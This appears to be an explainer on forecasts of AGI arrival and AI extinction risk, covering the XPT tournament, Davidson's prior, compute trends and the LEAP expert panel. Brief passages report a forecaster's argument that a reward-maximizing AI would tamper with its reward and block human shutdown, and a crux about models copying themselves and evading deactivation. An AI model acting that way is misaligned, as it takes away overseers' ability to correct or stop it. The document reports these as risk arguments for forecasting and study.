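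Differing views on when AGI will arrive don't explain most of the disagreement about extinction. The survey asked people to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, supposing that AGI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters said 1 percent and AI experts said 6 percent. In the tournament, the same respondents had forecast 0.225 and 2 percent without that supposition. Agreeing on AGI by 2070 would therefore shrink the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. When the question extended the deadline for extinction to 2200, the answers were 3 and 7 percent.

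### Did superforecasters argue from base rates?

Hadshar's excerpts from the written rationales show people on both sides combining base rates with arguments about how AI could kill people. This counts against the simple explanation that superforecasters relied on the first kind of argument and experts on the second. The rationales are imperfect evidence, though, because each team wrote a joint summary and usually grouped people by how high their forecasts were, without identifying the experts.

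People with low forecasts used the outside view, but some of the most detailed arguments for low extinction risk were about the mechanisms of extinction. Among the outside-view arguments, one team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had a record of extreme optimism. Another compared AGI to driverless cars, where the first 90 percent of the problem takes about 10 percent of the work. On mechanisms, one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Another argued that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Others expected the world's militaries to fight back, or people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

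People with high forecasts described mechanisms such as engineered pathogens or an AI that lowers oxygen levels to stop metal from corroding. One team's AI expert argued that an AI trained to maximize a reward would find it easier to tamper with the reward itself, and would then have to stop humans from shutting it down. But people with high forecasts also cited track records. One team noted that forecasters on the platform Hypermind had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks and overestimated it on the one most related to safety.

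The two sides often relied on different periods of AI history. According to one team's summary, quoted in Hadshar's post on timelines, people with short timelines projected from the last year or two of AI models, while others looked back over about 75 years of optimistic predictions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that many other superforecasters saw recent progress as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He thought the field had switched from overstating its progress to understating it. A base rate for failed AI predictions can't show whether this switch has happened.

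One team listed Davidson's forecast with higher estimates from other methods and classed them all as an argument for lower forecasts. Hadshar considered this a mistake and counted the passage as an argument for shorter timelines. Davidson's 8 percent chance by 2036 can seem high or low, depending on what the reader believed beforehand.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Superforecasters did move closer to one another. The spread of their estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38 percent over the tournament, while the spread among the few AI experts who answered grew by 35 percent.

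In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants weighed the evidence like ideal Bayesian reasoners. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to get embarrassing feedback. As support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range but not short-range forecasts, and overestimated how much risk others would see.

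The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable should also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extraordinary ones for 2100. The second shows that these participants misjudged their colleagues, which is a failure in a debate, but their colleagues could still be wrong about AI. The incentives probably did matter, because nobody could check a participant's own forecast for 2100, and the reciprocal score rewarded knowing what others believed, which participants could do without reconsidering their own views.

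Participants described more mundane obstacles. McCluskey thought the persuasion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions, and that discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks but went on for nearly three months. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, reported spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had trouble remembering their reasoning. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. A third participant kept wanting to set up calls because comment threads seemed inadequate for such complicated disagreements.

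Some comments reproduced under Hadshar's post were harsher. One participant said that the organizers had counted them as a superforecaster although they "really" weren't one, and that a teammate believed humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another recalled people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. These are anonymous recollections from a few teams. Medians also limit the effect of absurd answers, since an extreme number shifts the median no more than any other number on the same side of it, but they can't make up for low participation in the debate.

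### Were the experts unusually worried?

The institute acknowledges in its report that the experts may not represent their fields. It recruited partly through an open call on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked applicants about their views on existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members give AI risk high priority. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

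This probably raised the experts' AI forecasts, but it doesn't easily explain their other answers. Nuclear experts gave a 0.55 percent chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, about seven times the superforecasters' figure and more than five times Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from the same cause. A commenter on the announcement noted that one might have expected people influenced by effective altruism to give a lower figure. Perhaps experts who volunteer for a tournament on human extinction tend to worry more about their own subject than colleagues who decline.

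Dropouts made the sample even more selective. According to another commenter, 51 percent of experts and 19 percent of superforecasters left before the end. The commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and proposed testing this by giving everyone a personality questionnaire and recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison. These departures also left fewer experts to argue for their views in the mixed teams.

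The numbers in the question materials may also have influenced people. The background reading for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the organizers changed the format from percentages to odds and gave different examples. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, who already had considered views, and for superforecasters, who were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between the groups.

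The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and later used the AI model Claude 4.5 to check whether the journal version had taken up its evaluators' suggestions. Some changes seemed to reflect them, but several larger suggestions did not appear, including a request for more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators might be wrong, or that the changes might not have been warranted. The request for more statistics is reasonable because some medians are based on five people's forecasts. Even a narrow confidence interval, though, would show only how precisely the tournament had measured a group's median, not how uncertain each forecaster was.

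### Does short-range skill carry over?

Superforecasters earned their title on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and Tetlock had doubted that much longer forecasts would be useful. Commenters under Hadshar's post disagreed about what this implies for AI. One pointed out that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts at forecasting geopolitics, although the analysts knew more about the subject. Another replied that geopolitical events have fairly clear reference classes and AI does not, so expertise should count for more in forecasting AI. The first commenter answered that extinction by AI would involve some kind of struggle with humanity, which is partly a geopolitical question, and that AI researchers have no special knowledge of wars or future weapons.

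Both have a point, because a forecast of AI extinction combines questions about technology with questions about how governments and armies would respond. A good record on the second kind doesn't guarantee skill on the first. Good forecasters also don't all agree. Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, gave a 31 percent chance in January 2023 that an AI would pass a demanding Turing test by 2030. That is far above the 1 percent on the Bostrom question, though the two questions differed and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the XPT's short-range questions.

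### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

To find out whether better discussion would help, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 and published it as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and asked them to forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, with the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years (Matthews, Vox, 2024).

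Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group put the risk at about 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but they still converged very little. This makes poor engagement a less convincing explanation for the XPT's result, although nobody knows what effect 1,000 hours would have had. The journal version is Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

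The institute also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. Participants forecast whether certain events would happen by 2030 and said how they would revise their estimate of AI risk in either case. Weighting these revisions by the chance of each outcome shows how much each question is expected to narrow the gap between the groups. The best question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

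One important crux was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar independent body would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. A positive finding would have made both groups more worried. It would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they gave such a finding only about a 1 percent chance, so the expected increase was less than a hundredth of a percentage point. For the concerned group, another crux was a war between major powers lasting at least a year, perhaps because it could set off a race to build more powerful AI.

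Karger concluded that the groups differed mainly in their long-run expectations and in their general worldviews, such as how well they think regulators and other institutions respond to danger. The XPT had already provided some evidence of this, since people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war.

The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90 percent chance and the concerned group 88 percent. The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of such an outcome and the concerned group 40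 percent. The broader definition accounts for some of this agreement, and 22 people chosen for their opposing views can't represent everyone else. But these sceptics did not think AI was safe, and mostly expected people to have much longer to prepare.

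## How have these forecasts fared since they were made?

The XPT's participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more than experts. Davidson's conservative assumption about training runs also proved too low, since developers have almost reached the largest scale it allowed by 2036. The extinction forecasts are much harder to check, and the early results favor neither side.

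### The first XPT questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers, covering weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) counts 172 questions in total, apparently by counting parts of the 59 main questions separately.

Three of the AI results came from standard tests of language models: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages). For a fourth question, forecasters predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

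| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result roughly two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. But the same rapid improvement in language models was behind all four, so they probably count as only one or two independent results. The experts were also surprised, especially by the gold medal.

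Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress, as well as knowledge of the subject.

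Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

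This is a good result for simple outside views over two or three years. It is less reassuring about AI, because a rule that predicts no change always misses events that have never happened before, such as an AI winning Olympiad gold. Such a rule can score well on average and still miss the few changes that matter most.

### What the results imply about extinction

The correlations between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their worry about long-range risks were all close to zero. This weakens one argument for the superforecasters' low estimates, which was that the participants with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's answers, were the least worried. That pattern did not reappear when the institute scored forecasts against real events.

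The lack of correlation between accuracy and beliefs about AI risk doesn't show that the two groups' extinction forecasts are equally good. With only 38 questions, most about other subjects, a modest correlation would be hard to detect. Skill at forecasting a test score in 2024 may also have little to do with skill at forecasting whether humanity survives until 2100.

The AI results count against any low estimate that depends on slow progress. But many of the arguments for low estimates were about whether an AI could or would kill everyone, and scores on mathematics tests are not evidence about that. Assuming an early AGI had closed only part of the gap between the groups' estimates, so a superforecaster who accepted the experts' view of the pace of progress would probably still give a much lower chance of extinction than the experts.

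The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. If he has, the experts' forecast of 9 percent will look much better than the superforecasters' 1 percent, but if he hasn't, the result will give almost no evidence for either group. Other questions due that year cover American spending on computer research, the share of people in the labor force in rich countries, and the share of US output from software and information services. These may be more useful, because their answers can show whether AI is changing the economy even if nobody has declared that AGI exists.

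### Training runs have almost reached the conservative limit

To forecast from computing power, Davidson assumed that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million or $100 billion, and that computing would be a hundred times cheaper. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. Davidson's assumptions imply training runs about 2,000 or 2 million times larger.

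Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power in AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 3.2 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. The table shows how much of each path this increase covers. Davidson published the original chances of AGI, and the other figures are calculations from his assumptions and Epoch AI's estimate.

| | $100 million run | $100 billion run |
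|---|---|---|
| Computing power in 2036 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Share of the path from GPT-3 already used | 98% | 51% |
| Original chance of AGI by 2036 | 7% | 12% |
| Chance left if AGI is still absent | Under 0.2% | About 6% |

The last row uses the fact that, in Davidson's formula with one virtual success, the chance remaining after a run of failures equals the original chance multiplied by the share of trials still to come. On the conservative path, almost no trials are left for the next ten years.

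The conservative assumption underestimated how fast training runs would grow, so the 0.2 percent should not be taken as a forecast. A sensible user would replace that assumption with a larger figure for 2036, which would add trials and raise the probability again. The aggressive assumption may also turn out too low. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach the aggressive assumption's figure for 2036 in about four and a half years.

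The largest training run may also no longer be the right thing to count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* points out that counting only the final run leaves out the computing power spent on experiments. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its whole development probably took more computing power.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used far less. These runs were all smaller than Grok 4's, so they added no trials under Davidson's definition.

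In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. He guessed that a run the company had postponed to January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, two and a half times the conservative figure for 2036.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the gains mainly to better algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before it is trained further with reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, he thinks total training compute is now a much worse guide to ability than pretraining loss, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

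Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure too, because it leaves out what models learn in the second stage of training. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher, 149 to 137, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Davidson's researcher-year trials capture some algorithmic progress indirectly, since researchers produce it. Neither kind of trial depends on what the resulting systems can do.

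### The recalculated prior

If AGI in Davidson's sense is still absent at the end of 2026, his central calendar-year rule will include 70 failures instead of 64, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036 instead of sixteen. Davidson did not publish this calculation, but his formula would then put the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 at 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6 percent, down from 4.2 percent.

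Most of the fall comes from having fewer years left. At the start of 2021, the same rule gave a 2.7 percent chance of AGI within ten years, so six more failures barely changed the ten-year chance. The rule counts any result short of AGI as a failure, even a system that wins Olympiad gold, so those six failures would have had the same effect if AI had made no progress since 2020.

Davidson's blended forecast gives more weight to AGI being impossible with each year that passes without it, however much AI improves. He deliberately left out evidence of such improvement for readers to add themselves.

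Sempere compared Davidson's 8 percent forecast with Laplace's rule as though both assumed no AGI until 2028. Davidson replied that his forecast assumed no AGI only through 2020. Assuming none through 2028 would lower his central estimate to about 4 percent and the top of his range to about 9 percent. Scaling the estimate in the same proportion would put it at about 5 percent at the end of 2026.

His more recent work is about how AI progress happens. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers whether AI could speed up its own development through better software alone. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Such scale dependence makes runaway progress through software less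 likely, though he thinks the effect is small. His analysis takes an inside view and concerns the speed of progress rather than the date of AGI.

### What forecasters say now

The Forecasting Research Institute has also started asking the same people about AI repeatedly. *Introducing LEAP* describes its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Unlike the XPT, the panel can show how forecasts change as AI develops.

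*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the early forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The forecast had rated success more likely than not, but people who gave that probability for 2040 probably didn't expect success within about a year.

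The panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
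- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same post gives a stricter description that requires AI to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. On the assumption that this would happen, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 percent chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

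These dates seem earlier than they are because they are conditional. Combining the experts' medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80 percent), and the unconditional chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. The same calculation gives about 20 percent by 2039, which is still well above what Davidson's prior now implies for 2036. The panel's definition is easier to meet than his in some respects, because it allows a higher cost and doesn't require AI to match the very best humans.

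In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did, but in this survey their median is three years earlier than the experts'. The questions and the people differ, so this alone doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Better evidence comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who forecast, in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Nearly three quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

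Some of the panel's newest forecasts were already close to coming true during the survey. METR measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with an 80 percent success rate. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left.

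### Vote shares reported as probabilities

The most serious published criticism of the panel is about a question in its first survey that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance, but the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030.

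Yarrow Bouchard explained the difference in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025). Someone who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of panelists will choose the slow scenario should answer 30 percent, and so should someone who is 99 percent sure, so the answer doesn't show how sure either of them is.

The blogger titotal took up the argument with the institute. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that even the probability that the panel will choose a scenario can differ from the probability that the scenario will happen. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects the panel to declare it 90 percent of the time if it happens and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel will declare rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 percent. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading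 the question, which was three and a half pages long, including its scenarios.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended asking about the panel because researchers can check the answers in 2030, while people may still disagree about which scenario came true. He also said that other evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. Surveys like this do need questions that can be scored, but they can also ask for a direct probability, as titotal recommended. That would make the survey longer, and one of the report's authors warned that longer surveys produce worse answers.

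Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option. It included household robots that load dishwashers, and AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Bouchard put the chance of these capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. The report's author replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. METR's result in May 2026 makes Bouchard's estimate look much too low for the software part, though it has no bearing on the robots. The objection to the format still holds, because someone who expected almost no progress had to choose the same option as someone who expected everything in the slow scenario.

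A separate complaint concerned the institute's summary of a later survey about when AI would beat superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the word "bullish" in the summary and said the full report gave a very different account. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer.

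Respondents to the 2026 question on AGI give a probability and a date, which avoids the confusion over vote shares. But they are still forecasting the panel's verdict, so a respondent who expects AGI in 2045, and expects most panelists to take five more years to accept it, should answer 2050.
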